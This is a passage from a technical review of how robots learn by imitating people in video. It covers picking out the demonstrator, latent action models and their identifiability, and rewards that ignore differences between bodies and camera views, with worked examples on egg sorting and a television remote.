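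Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOnWorld*, address the problem more directly. They needed clean recordings of the wearer's hands to train a video generator, but existing software also returned bystanders' hands and objects that looked like hands. Simple rules did not reliably pick out the wearer's hands. A rule that the wearer's hands point up the image, for example, fails when the wearer points a hand down or a bystander's hand points up.

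Their solution is to check whether the detected hands could belong to the person wearing the camera. The software fixes the head of a digital human body at the camera, then tries to place the wrists where the estimator found hands, using a single body shape for the whole clip. It keeps a hand only if this body can reach it in every frame where the hand appears. The hands of someone sitting across the table usually fail this test, but those of someone leaning over the wearer's shoulder might pass, especially if the wearer's own hand on that side is out of view.

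Chen and colleagues found that the hands they rejected had many of the same orientations as the hands they kept. This is good evidence against the simple rules, but it does not measure how often the body test picks the wrong person.

People, or models following people's instructions, have usually made the scene easier before any such test. Chen and colleagues kept only clips whose descriptions included one of 16 verbs, such as "paint" or "grab", which removed about 90% of their source collection. *ActiveMimic* (2026) uses a vision-language model with a written prompt to keep only the intervals where the wearer purposefully handles objects. A second model drops outdoor activities and any clip in which the wearer handles another person, so a robot trained on the result would not see someone helping a child into a coat.

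### Finding a person from across the room

In third-person video, a system must find the whole person. *MoViC* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that copies someone standing in front of an ordinary webcam. A detector draws a box around each person and marks the main joints. A second program fits a digital body to the boxed person about ten times a second. The system converts this body's pose into targets for the robot and predicts the movement between updates, so the controller receives 50 targets a second.

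The system chooses a demonstrator and fits a body only when exactly one detection has a confidence above 0.75, so it chooses neither person if two are clearly visible. But if a chair hides most of the operator while a visitor stands in the open, the visitor may be the only detection above the threshold, and the system would then choose the wrong person. A later check rejects poses that fit badly with the recent motion. Han and colleagues caution that this check cannot catch every error, and a visitor who moves smoothly could get past it.

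In recorded video, a tracker can follow a chosen person through a crowd. *MHRGait* (2026), a paper on recognising people by their walk, uses separate software to track one person and mask out the rest of each frame before fitting a body model. Something other than the tracker must first choose that person. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) avoids the issue by assuming that the video clearly shows "the person" and that nothing else in the scene moves.

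*MoViC* fits the body with Meta's SAM 3D Body (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to take an image cropped around one person. A user can also mark some joints or supply a mask, which helps when people overlap. The program outputs the settings of a *parametric body model*, a digital body in which a fixed set of adjustable numbers controls shape and pose.

SMPL, from 2015, is probably the most widely used model of this kind. SAM 3D Body uses a newer one, the Momentum Human Rig, which Ferguson, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *MHR*, describe. Leaving aside some details of scaling, its surface is

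$$X = M\big(\bar X + B^s(\beta^s) + B^f(\beta^f) + B^p(\theta),\ \theta\big).$$

The calculation starts with a standard body surface $\bar X$. It adds the person's build, $B^s$, and facial expression, $B^f$, then a correction, $B^p$, for how flesh changes shape around bent joints. The function $M$ bends the result to fit a skeleton in the pose $\theta$. The skeleton has 127 joints and 204 adjustable numbers, of which 136 control the pose and 68 control bone lengths and other proportions. Another 45 numbers control build and 72 control expression.

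Ferguson and colleagues made many choices about what a human body can be in their model. They chose the joints and set their limits by hand, and an artist sculpted the expressions. They learned body shapes from 7,110 scans, after removing about half of the original set because the subjects were under age or the scans were otherwise unsuitable. They also added a mirror image of every scan, then removed the components that represented differences between the two sides of the body. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (2025) points out that models built from scans can represent only a limited range of bodies, and that researchers had to make a separate one for infants.

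To label the training photographs, an early version of SAM 3D Body estimated where the joints were, and trained annotators corrected the estimates. They marked a joint as not visible if it was too hidden to place accurately. Software then fitted the digital body to the corrected joints. The full training set, which also included multi-camera recordings and synthetic images, had about 7 million images.

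The average joint error is 54.8 mm on 3DPW, a dataset that also supplied training images, and 61.7 mm on EMDB, which did not. Other people in the image make joints considerably harder to locate. Yang and colleagues measured the share of body joints that the program placed close enough to the right spot, averaged over several tolerances. The average was 90.8% in ordinary photographs, 74.8% when people touched or interacted, and 70.8% when they overlapped.

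### Choosing where to watch from

A robot with a movable camera can improve its view. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Singla and colleagues (2023) study a learner that chooses one of several viewpoints before each demonstration. The demonstrator is already identified, so the remaining question is how much the available views reveal about the behaviour that earns reward.

They first suppose that reward is a weighted sum of features of the scene, $\langle w, \phi(s,a)\rangle$, and that view $v$ shows only $A_v\,\phi(s,a)$, where the matrix $A_v$ may mix features or leave some out. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. If the learner's policy $\pi^L$ matches the expert's policy $\pi^E$ to within $\epsilon$ divided by the number of views, in every view, then

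$$\left|\langle w,\ \mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi^L)\rangle\right| < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(\bar A)} + \rho(\bar A; w)\,\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi).$$

The left side is the gap in total reward. The matrix $\bar A$ stacks all the views. If the views only faintly reveal some combination of features, $\sigma(\bar A)$ is small, and a small mismatch can lead to a large gap in reward. The quantity $\rho$ measures how much the reward depends on features that no view reveals, and $\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest difference in feature totals between any two policies. If the views together reveal every feature, a learner that matches the expert exactly in each view earns the same reward.

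This guarantee does not hold when the reward depends on how features combine. For example, one camera might show only the colour of each egg a person picks up, and another only the carton it goes into. The person puts brown eggs in the left carton and white eggs in the right. A robot that sees each demonstration through only one of the cameras can learn that half the eggs are brown and that half go into the left carton. It could match both records perfectly and still put every egg in the wrong carton. Klein and colleagues prove that the relative loss can be unlimited in such cases, even when the views jointly contain all the information.

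The experiments used simulated agents. In one test, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and only one of six views showed anything useful. Learners that picked views at random failed. The best learner favoured views that differed from one another and trained a separate network for each view to compare its own behaviour with the expert's. No method was best on both tasks. Every experiment had only one expert, so the learner never had to choose between demonstrators.

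### Five hard cases

The five cases below test what "the demonstrator" means, which recordings of one person working alone in plain view rarely do. The predictions follow from how the systems work, not from experiments.

If a person sorts eggs beside a large mirror, a person detector will probably return two people, and the rule in *MoViC* would then ignore both. If only the reflection is in view, the detector returns one person, but the body model fits a left hand where she used her right. The learner should count one demonstrator, undo the left-right reversal, and keep the reflection, because it may be the only clear view of her fingers.

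If the demonstrator wears the camera and her face appears in a mirror, the filter in *RynnVLA-001* would discard the clip. The result of the reach test in *HandsOnWorld* depends on how close she is to the mirror. With her eyes a metre from the glass and her hand 60 cm from it, the reflected hand appears 1.6 metres from her eyes, which is out of reach. If she leans in until her eyes are 40 cm from the glass and her hand is 10 cm from it, the reflected hand appears only 50 cm from her eyes, and the software could accept it as her other hand.

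A detector may well return a box for a person on a television in the kitchen, since that figure also has a human shape, and the body model will fit a body to it. The robot should ignore the figure if the television happens to be on while someone sorts eggs, but treat it as the demonstrator if someone is playing the video to teach the robot how to sort eggs. To tell these situations apart, the robot needs to know which behaviour the person in the room wants it to copy, and detecting the edge of the screen would not tell it that.

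When two people carry a sofa, a detector should return both, though the scores above suggest that the fitted bodies will be less accurate. Choosing only one leaves out part of the behaviour, because the sofa's path depends on both carriers. A robot that will take over one end needs to learn that carrier's role and treat the other carrier as someone to respond to. Two robots that will do the whole job need to learn both roles and the timing between them. If one carrier wears the camera, filtering out the partner's hands would make the sofa appear to move partly by itself.

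Suppose the person sorting eggs has a prosthetic hook that opens and closes. The detector will probably find her, since most of her body looks typical. But the body model always includes two hands with human fingers, and its designers removed left-right differences in build, so it would probably represent the hook as a badly fitted hand or add fingers that aren't there. The learner needs the hook's actual position and how far it is open. Mapping the hook to a robot's two-jawed gripper would be easier than mapping a five-fingered hand, but the body model's output wouldn't show the hook.

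Finally, a person in another room steers a robot arm that sorts the eggs. A person detector run on video of the kitchen finds nobody, or finds a bystander uninvolved in the task. A second robot meant to reproduce the movement should watch the arm, since video of the operator's thumbs on a joystick would be of little use without the rule that turns thumb movements into arm movements. But if the second robot is meant to learn the purpose of the sorting, so that it can handle a cracked egg correctly, it needs to attribute that purpose to the operator, because the arm has none of its own.

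A human shape is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being the source of a behaviour. The remote operator is a source but does not appear in the picture, and the reflection has a human shape but is not a separate source. Better detectors would help with the sofa and the hook, where the problem is partly an inaccurate fit, but even a perfect detector would leave the television ambiguous. Tracing the cause of the movement would not be enough either. In the remote case, the cause is the operator, and a system should look to the operator for the aim but not for the arm's path.

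## Inferring actions from video when none are labelled

Detectors can give a robot the positions of a person's hands in a video, but not actions to copy, and they depend on images that people have labelled. A *latent action model* does its main training without action labels or labelled images. It compares two successive frames and infers a short code, the latent action, that ideally represents what the agent did between them. Because nothing in the model represents a hand or a person, whether the code describes the demonstrator's action depends on what else changes in the video and on how the demonstrator behaves.

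### Two networks and a bottleneck

Most later systems follow LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced. LAPO trains two neural networks together. The inverse model $f$ takes the frames before and after a step, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z_t$. The forward model $g$ takes the first frame and the code and tries to rebuild the second frame:

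$$z_t = f(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = g(o_t, z_t).$$

Training adjusts both networks to make the average error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\big\|^2 .$$

Without a further restriction, this problem has a trivial solution in which the inverse model copies the entire second frame into the code and the forward model outputs the code unchanged. The error is zero, but the code for lifting an egg is a picture of the lifted egg and doesn't represent the lifting motion separately.

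LAPO avoids this by making the code too small to hold a whole frame. It replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited list, a technique called vector quantization. The forward model already has the first frame, so the code only needs to carry what changed. In a world without randomness, the agent's action is a very short description of that change. Schmidt and Jiang hypothesized that heavy compression would push the code towards the true action.

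Once the inverse model works, it can label every pair of frames in the video with a code. Behavioural cloning then trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame. This policy cannot control anything yet, because it outputs codes rather than button presses or motor commands. The last step trains a small decoder to translate codes into real actions, using a few examples that include both.

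Schmidt and Jiang tested this on 16 video games, with about 8 million frames from expert computer players. A decoder trained on about 200 labelled steps was enough to beat a policy that had learned from 4 million steps of trial and error. In most games the codes formed clusters that closely matched the true actions, though not one-to-one. In BigFish, each true action had four separate clusters, probably because the same action has different effects in different parts of the game.

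The design has two limits. If an action has a delayed effect, the model places the action at the moment the effect becomes visible. If much of the change between frames is random, the inverse model has trouble fitting the useful part into a small code.

### From games to robots

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to turn video into playable worlds. They trained on 30,000 hours of internet footage of two-dimensional platform games and allowed only eight codes. After training, they discarded the inverse model and let a human player choose the code, from which another network generated the next frame. The codes have no names, so a new player has to try each one to find out what it does. They found that each code had the same effect across different starting images.

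Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, applied the method to robots and called it LAPA. They inferred codes for 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects and trained a vision-language model to predict the codes from an image and an instruction. They then replaced the model's output layer and fine-tuned the model on 150 labelled robot demonstrations for each of three tasks.

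On a real robot arm, the model pretrained on human video scored 34.0% on average, against 21.2% for the same model without pretraining. Another model, pretrained on a large robot dataset with action labels, scored 30.8%. Each score comes from only 54 trials, so the lead of about three points over that model means little. The gain of about 13 points over no pretraining is better evidence that human video helped. LAPA was weaker at fine movements. A version pretrained on robot video often reached the object but closed the gripper too early.

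Ye and colleagues also noticed that some codes represented camera movements, which they saw as a possible advantage for tasks such as navigation. This could be a problem for a robot meant to copy a person's hands, because the codes record changes in the picture regardless of what causes them.

The method is still widely used. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, compared 41 design choices on three simulated robot benchmarks. Among seven ways of producing the codes, the original LAPO design had the highest average success rate, 73.3%. A much simpler method averaged 72.8%. It runs both frames through an existing image-recognition network and compresses the difference between the outputs.

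Systems that learn from egocentric human video use latent actions in several ways. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, trained a video-prediction model on such video with latent actions as input, then adapted it to accept a particular robot's actions. Wang and colleagues describe other systems, including ViPRA, which predicts future frames and latent actions together and then trains a decoder on robot data. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) notes that most such pipelines still use a small labelled set to turn latent actions into physical controls. Usually, then, only the pretraining does without action labels.

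### The code follows whatever varies most

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced both neural networks with linear maps, which makes it possible to work out exactly what the code contains. In their model a frame is a list of numbers $o$, and the next frame is

$$o' = o + q + \epsilon, \qquad q = Xa .$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrator's action, and the matrix $X$ converts it into a visible change $q$. Everything else that changes goes into $\epsilon$, which the authors call exogenous noise: a flickering light, a shaking camera, another person. The inverse model is $z = Co + Do'$ and the forward model is $\hat o' = Ao + Bz$. Substituting one into the other gives the error

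$$o' - \hat o' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o + (I - BD)(q + \epsilon).$$

Suppose the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame. Training can then choose $A$ so that the first bracket is zero, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(BD - I)(q + \epsilon)\big\|^2 .$$

The product $BD$ compresses the total change into the narrow code and expands it again. Finding the best such product is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most and drops the rest. The remaining loss equals the total variance of the dropped directions. Since $q$ and $\epsilon$ appear only as a sum, the loss does not favour changes caused by the demonstrator over other changes.

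For example, suppose the code can hold only one number. The demonstrator's hand produces changes with a variance of 1, and someone walking behind her produces changes with a variance of 4 in a different part of the picture. The loss is 4 if the code describes the hand and 1 if it describes the passer-by, so training will produce a code that describes the passer-by.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with eight dimensions for the demonstrator's actions and eight for the other agents'. They scaled the demonstrator's visible effect to a standard deviation of 1. When the other agents' effect had a standard deviation of 0.5, the code captured the demonstrator's actions first, and a code with eight dimensions was ideal. When it was 2.0, the code captured the other agents' actions first. No code size then isolated the demonstrator's actions, because a small code captured mostly the other agents'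 actions and a larger one captured both.

Noise from a camera sensor is much less harmful. It adds equal variance in every direction, so the directions of greatest variance don't change. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it made almost no difference to the result.

One remedy is to remove clips in which things other than the demonstrator move a lot, as many egocentric video pipelines already do. Another is to label a few actions. Zhang and colleagues supplied true actions for 1% of the samples and added a loss term that rewards the model for predicting them from the code. The code then captured the demonstrator's actions under noise that had made the unlabelled version fail. Their proof covers only an idealised case, in which the added term has unlimited weight and the noise never overlaps with the effects of the actions. The simulations suggest that a modest weight can be enough, at least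 in a linear world.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found the same problem with real neural networks. They recorded four simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, and made the recordings harder to learn from by adding background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. LAPO did worse than behavioural cloning trained only on the few labelled recordings.

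In these conditions a tight bottleneck can be counterproductive, because if the background explains more of the change than the body does, a small code has room for the background and not for the action. Nikulin and colleagues therefore removed the quantization and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. Together with some other changes, this made the true action about eight times easier to recover from the code with a linear predictor. But the policy's performance only doubled, probably because the policy now had to predict thousands of numbers that mostly described the background. Bu and colleagues likewise found that this kind of linear test is a poor predictor of a robot's performance.

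Labels helped far more. When Nikulin and colleagues used true actions for 2.5% of the data while the code was still being learned, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average. The policy reached a score of 0.44, still less than half the score of behavioural cloning with every action labelled, which is set to 1.

Researchers have looked for substitutes that are easier to obtain than labels. *LAFP* (2026) lists several, including optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves), the robot's skeleton and written instructions. The evidence for optical flow is mixed. *LAFP* describes it as a way to stabilise training when labels are very scarce, but in Bu and colleagues' comparison, adding it to LAPO lowered the average success rate from 73.3% to 69.1%.

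They also disagree with Nikulin and colleagues about quantization. On a benchmark that changed the robot's starting position, a quantized code did best, with 51.7% success against 44.5% for an unquantized one. Quantization, which restricts the model to a limited list of codes, may help when the robot is the main thing moving and hurt when the background moves too.

Ordinary web video adds a further difficulty because it shows many different bodies. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that codes learned from such video mainly describe changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera. A code might stand for "something moves right in the lower left corner", whether the thing is a hand, a dog or a car. The codes were still useful for planning once a controller had been trained to translate known actions into them.

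### When a code keeps its meaning

Even if only the demonstrator moves, the learned code may not match her actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) studies this case. The demonstrator has a finite set of actions, and the current frame $x$ and the action $a$ determine the next frame, $x' = g(x,a)$. Lachapelle wants the learned code to have three properties.

- Determinism: the same action in the same state always gives the same code.
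- Disentanglement: the code for an action does not depend on the state.
- Informativeness: two different actions never share a code.

Lachapelle illustrates the second property with a task that has two actions, left and right. In one state, code 1 means left and code 2 means right. In another, the meanings are swapped. The forward model can still predict every frame perfectly, because it receives both the state and the code. But a decoder that receives only the code cannot determine which way to move the robot. It would also need the state, and therefore more labelled examples. Something like this probably happened in LAPO's game experiments, where a decoder given only the code stopped improving as Schmidt and Jiang added more labels.

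To study when training avoids such results, Lachapelle lets the inverse model choose codes at random, with probabilities $\hat q(\hat a \mid x, x')$, and adds a penalty for randomness:

$$\min_{\hat g,\,\hat q}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim \hat q}\,\big\|x' - \hat g(x,\hat a)\big\|^2 + \beta\,H\big(\hat q(\cdot\mid x,x')\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the inverse model always picks the same code for a given pair of frames, and $\beta$ is a positive weight. Both networks must be continuous, meaning that their outputs do not jump when the frames change slightly. There must be at least as many available codes as actions, but nobody has to know the exact number of actions.

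Lachapelle then proves that four assumptions about the demonstrations are enough.

| Assumption | In the egg example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each action's effect varies continuously with the state | Shifting the bowl by a millimetre only slightly changes where a push leaves the egg | With assumption 2, determinism |
| 2. Different actions always have different effects | Pushing left and pushing right never produce the same next frame | With assumption 1, determinism |
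| 3. The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region | She does not push left only at the two far ends of the counter | Disentanglement |
| 4. For any two actions, the regions of states in which she takes them overlap | At some point on the counter, she might push either way | Informativeness |

The first two assumptions guarantee that a solution with zero error and zero entropy exists. Any optimum of the training objective must then also have zero entropy, so its codes are deterministic.

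Assumption 3 works because the codes are discrete. The code for "left" can't change from 1 to 2 within a connected region, because the jump would violate continuity. If she pushes left only at the far ends of the counter, the region splits into two disconnected parts, and the code can have a different meaning in each.

Under assumption 4, there is a state in which the demonstrator might go left or right. If both actions had the same code, the forward model would get the same inputs in both cases but would have to produce different frames. It cannot do so without error, so the two actions must have different codes.

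The method fails when the demonstrator is fully predictable, because the forward model doesn't need the code. Suppose she always puts brown eggs in the left carton and white eggs in the right one. Once a frame shows a brown egg in her hand, the forward model can predict that the hand will move left. The inverse model could output code 1 for every movement, and the error would still be zero. Assumption 4 fails here, since there is no state in which she might choose either carton. The theorem still covers a predictable demonstrator if her "left" states and "right" states touch at a border, because a continuous forward model cannot switch abruptly from one prediction to the other. But a large neural network can come very close to doing so, so this exception probably offers little protection in practice.

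The linear model leads to the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues show that the forward model absorbs the predictable part of the demonstrator's behaviour, so the code may hold only the unpredictable part. In their simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information the code contained about the actions. They suggest using data from people or robots that try things out. This fits poorly with imitation learning's usual preference for expert demonstrations, because experts tend to be consistent.

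When Lachapelle's assumptions hold, the codes are identifiable up to relabelling, meaning that the video determines which movements count as the same action, but not whether "left" is code 1 or code 2. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses this result as one step in a proof about recovering actions from only part of a scene.

### The television and the unseen remote control

Lachapelle's analysis leaves out randomness, which is the focus of Schur (2026), *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*. Schur imagines a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The video would look the same whether the television was faulty and changing channels by itself or someone out of frame was using a remote control.

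More footage does not resolve the ambiguity. If the channel changes in half of all time steps, the viewer may be pressing a button half the time, with every press changing the channel. Or the viewer may be choosing equally often between two buttons, one of which changes the channel 75% of the time and the other 25%. Schur uses these proportions to prove that a single demonstrator's behaviour does not, in general, reveal the actions or their effects, even up to relabelling.

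Several viewers can provide more information. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is the natural suspect. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, their choices must be making the difference, provided that viewers affect the television only through the remote. In symbols, let $e$ be the viewer and $k$ the number of possible actions. Then

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_{a=1}^{k} p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o).$$

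The left side is visible in the data. The right side contains the effects of each action, which are the same for every viewer, and each viewer's policy $\pi_e$. For a fixed state $o$, these quantities form matrices that satisfy $P = T\Pi$. Each column of $P$ describes what happens with one viewer, each column of $T$ describes the effect of one action, and each column of $\Pi$ is one viewer's policy.

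Many pairs $T$ and $\Pi$ can produce the same $P$. Schur's rule is to choose the pair with the smallest $\det(T^\top T)$, which is the squared volume that the columns of $T$ span. In effect, this makes the actions as similar as the data allow. Schur proves that this rule recovers the true actions, up to relabelling, if $P$ has rank $k$ (which requires the actions' effects to be truly distinct) and the viewers' policies are "sufficiently scattered", a precise form of diversity.

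The following numbers test what that diversity requires. They are an original calculation and do not come from Schur. The channel changes only when somebody presses the button. Viewer A presses it in 10% of time steps and viewer B in 50%. With the first row for "channel stays" and the second for "channel changes", the visible data are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

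Suppose the model looks for two actions, which change the channel with probabilities $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is the smaller. Each viewer mixes the two, so both observed rates must lie between $p$ and $q$. That requires $p \le 0.1$ and $q \ge 0.5$. The squared volume is

$$\det(T^\top T) = (q-p)^2 .$$

| Explanation | First action changes the channel | Second action changes the channel | Squared volume |
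|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| One of many compromises | 5% | 75% | 0.49 |
| The minimum | 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

The rule picks the last row. It returns one "action" that changes the channel 10% of the time, which viewer A always takes, and another that changes it 50% of the time, which viewer B always takes. Both are wrong, because the rule treats each viewer's habit as a separate button and attributes the viewers' randomness to the television.

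Suppose there are two more viewers, one who never presses the button and one who always does. The channel never changes for the first and always changes for the second, so $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, and only the true explanation fits the data. The rule becomes useful if the television misses one press in ten. The viewer who always presses then sees the channel change 90% of the time, and the data allow any $q$ from 0.9 to 1. The volume is smallest at 0.9, which is the correct value.

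This agrees with Schur's theorem. Part of the scattering condition is that the cone spanned by the viewers' policies must contain every vector $y$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i \ \ge\ \sqrt{k-1}\;\|y\| .$$

With two actions, this becomes $y_1 + y_2 \ge \sqrt{y_1^2 + y_2^2}$, which holds for every vector whose two entries are both non-negative. The policies must therefore span that entire quadrant, including its edges, which are the policies "never press" and "always press". Viewers A and B cover only part of it, so the theorem does not apply to them. Their data meet the rank condition, so the failure is due entirely to too little diversity in their policies. The error shrinks as the policies approach the edges. If the two viewers pressed the button 1% and 99% of the time, the rule would return actions that change the channel 1% and 99% of the time, which is nearly right.

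With three actions, the same calculation gives a looser condition, because no demonstrator has to use one action exclusively. Six demonstrators would be enough if each took one action three-quarters of the time and another a quarter of the time, and together they covered all six combinations. But for every action, there must still be a demonstrator who never takes it in the state in question. This requirement is hard for a video collection to meet because it applies separately to each state.

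The theorem applies to each state separately, so the action labels could differ between states, as in Lachapelle's left/right example. Schur rules this out with assumptions similar to Lachapelle's. If the set of states is connected and each action's effect varies continuously across it, the same labelling must hold in every state. If the states fall into separate regions, each region can have its own labelling.

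Schur's result also requires knowing the number of actions $k$ and who the demonstrator is in each recording. The demonstrator is easy to identify with head-mounted cameras, because each camera has one wearer. In a video of two people at one counter, somebody must decide whose policy the recording shows before applying the theorem.

The requirement that demonstrators affect the world only through their actions is also hard to meet. If viewer B owns a less reliable television, the model will wrongly attribute the difference to B's choices. Differences between people's bodies cause a similar problem, because the same action can then have different effects. For example, the same attempt to lift a heavy pan may succeed for one person and fail for another. Schur proposes a way to train neural networks according to the theorem but reports no experiments with it.

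### What a few action labels do

When a code is correct up to relabelling, labels are needed only to match its values to actions. One labelled press of the remote control is enough to establish which of the two values means "press". With more actions, a few labelled examples of each would be enough, at least if the codes keep their meaning across states. LAPO uses labels in this way, only to translate codes that already exist.

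Labels added after the code is learned cannot fix a code that describes the wrong thing. If the code describes how a passer-by moved, for example, it cannot be translated into what the demonstrator did. Nikulin and colleagues gave every method the same labelled examples, so their gain came from using the labels earlier, while the code was being learned. *LAFP* reports that other studies agree, finding clear improvements when about 10% of the data are labelled.

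These results are less encouraging for human video because the labelled and unlabelled data in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, and in Nikulin and colleagues' main experiments, came from the same body in the same kind of scene. A robot that learns from people usually has labels only for its own movements. Nikulin and colleagues tested a similar case by training on three simulated bodies and taking labels only from a fourth. Using the labels early still helped, but the result was no better than behavioural cloning on those labels alone, so the video of the other bodies did not improve performance.

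LAPA, by contrast, did gain from human video. Its clips showed people handling objects, which is close to what the robot had to do, whereas video of a running cheetah contains little that helps a humanoid learn to walk. The moving backgrounds in Nikulin and colleagues' test may also have contributed to the difference. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

Labels supplied early in training also determine whose movements count as actions, which the frames alone leave open. Whoever supplies the labels therefore chooses the demonstrator, even without drawing a box around her. Suppose one person at a counter is sorting eggs while another washes up. Labels that record the sorter's movements push the code towards the sorter, while labels that record the other person's movements should produce a code for washing up from the same video and networks.

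## Learning a reward that does not depend on whose body is shown

A latent action describes a movement that a robot with a different body may be unable to make. The robot could instead learn from video how to score its own attempts, then find suitable movements by trial and error. For this to work, the score must depend on how well the eggs are packed and not on whether the picture shows a human or a robot.

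### A classifier that must not recognise the environment

Stadie and colleagues built on a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator earns reward for behaviour that the classifier takes for the expert's. Burnwal and colleagues give the reward that a perfectly trained classifier $c^*$ produces:

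$$r(s,a) = \log c^*(s,a) - \log\big(1-c^*(s,a)\big) = \log\frac{\mu^E(s,a)}{\mu^\pi(s,a)} .$$

Here $\mu^E(s,a)$ measures how often the expert is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ measures the same for the imitator. The reward is positive for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the imitator does.

With third-person demonstrations, the classifier can tell the demonstrator from the imitator by appearance instead of behaviour. If the demonstrator's pole is a different colour from the imitator's, the classifier can rely on colour alone, and then nothing the imitator does with its pole will improve its reward.

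Stadie and colleagues therefore put a feature extractor $F$ in front, which turns each image $o_t$ into a list of features $\sigma_t$. Two classifiers use these features. The expert classifier $R$ receives the features of two images four frames apart and estimates whether an expert or a non-expert produced them. It gets two images because a single one can't show whether an agent far from its target is heading towards it. The domain classifier $D$ tries to work out from one image's features whether the image shows the demonstrator's environment or the imitator's. Training minimises

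$$\sum_t \mathrm{CE}\big(R(\sigma_t,\sigma_{t+4}),\,c_t\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(G(\sigma_t)),\,d_t\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The label $c_t$ records whether an expert was acting, and $d_t$ records which environment the image shows. $G$ passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. As a result, $D$ learns to recognise the environment while $F$ learns to remove the information $D$ uses to do so. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this removal counts in training $F$.

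The system alternates between training these networks and training the imitator's policy. The policy's reward is the expert classifier's estimated probability that an expert produced the frames.

The method needs labelled failures as well as successes from the demonstrator's environment, so Stadie and colleagues collected recordings there from both an expert and a non-expert. With successes alone, the labels "expert" and "demonstrator's environment" would apply to exactly the same images, so a feature extractor that hid the environment would also hide whether the demonstrator succeeded.

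They tested the method on three simulated tasks, each in two versions.

| Task | What differs between the two versions |
|---|---|
| A point moves to a target | Camera angle, colour of the target |
| A two-jointed arm reaches a target | Camera angle, length of the arm, colour of the target |
| An agent balances a pendulum | Colour of the pendulum |

The imitator learned a reasonable policy on all three tasks, though first-person demonstrations worked better. Removing the domain classifier hurt performance on every task, while removing the second image had little effect. For the moving point, the final reward fell steadily as the difference between the two camera angles grew. None of these experiments shows a person, and the bodies differ only in arm length. The results are good evidence that a learner can ignore colour and some changes of camera, but they provide little evidence about hands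 and grippers.

The pendulum task also failed when the researchers changed the camera angle. The task has no target to reach, and too little information remained after the extractor removed everything that revealed the camera angle. A poorly chosen $\lambda$ can cause similar damage. If it is too small, learning is slower and the features still reveal the environment. If it is too large, the extractor destroys information so quickly that the expert classifier can't recover an accurate reward.

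A simple calculation, made for this report and not by Stadie and colleagues, may explain why. Suppose that half of the demonstrator's recordings are successes and that the imitator succeeds in 10% of its attempts. A feature that perfectly indicated success would be on in 50% of the demonstrator's recordings and 10% of the imitator's. Given equally many recordings from each, a domain classifier that guessed "demonstrator" whenever the feature was on, and "imitator" otherwise, would be right 70% of the time. Training the extractor to confuse the domain classifier therefore favors removing the feature that the reward needs, and with a large $\lambda$ this outweighs the benefit of keeping it. The conflict fades as the imitator's success rate approaches 50%. This fits the training runs, which were unstable at first because the domain classifier disrupted the reward, then settled after several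 rounds, but nobody tested the explanation.

### Two methods that learn from timing

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, replaced labels with a second camera. Two people with smartphones filmed the same scene at the same time. A network $f$ then learned to turn each image into 32 numbers, called an embedding, such that

$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + m < \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 .$$

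The images $x^a$ and $x^p$ show the same moment from two cameras, $x^n$ shows a different moment in the same recording, and $m$ is a margin. The network must therefore give similar embeddings to two views of a half-full cup, even if they look quite different, and a different embedding to a later view of the fuller cup, even if it looks almost the same as one of them. It can only do both by ignoring the viewpoint and registering what changes over time, such as the level of the liquid or the position of the hand.

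To teach a robot to pour, Sermanet and colleagues compared frame $t$ of the robot's attempt with frame $t$ of one human demonstration. With embeddings $w_t$ and $v_t$, the reward was

$$R = -\alpha\|w_t-v_t\|^2 - \beta\sqrt{\gamma+\|w_t-v_t\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The first term matters most when the embeddings are far apart, and the second when they are close and the robot needs precision. A real robot arm learned to pour beads consistently after ten rounds of ten attempts. It failed with the other embeddings they tried, including a version trained without the matched camera views.

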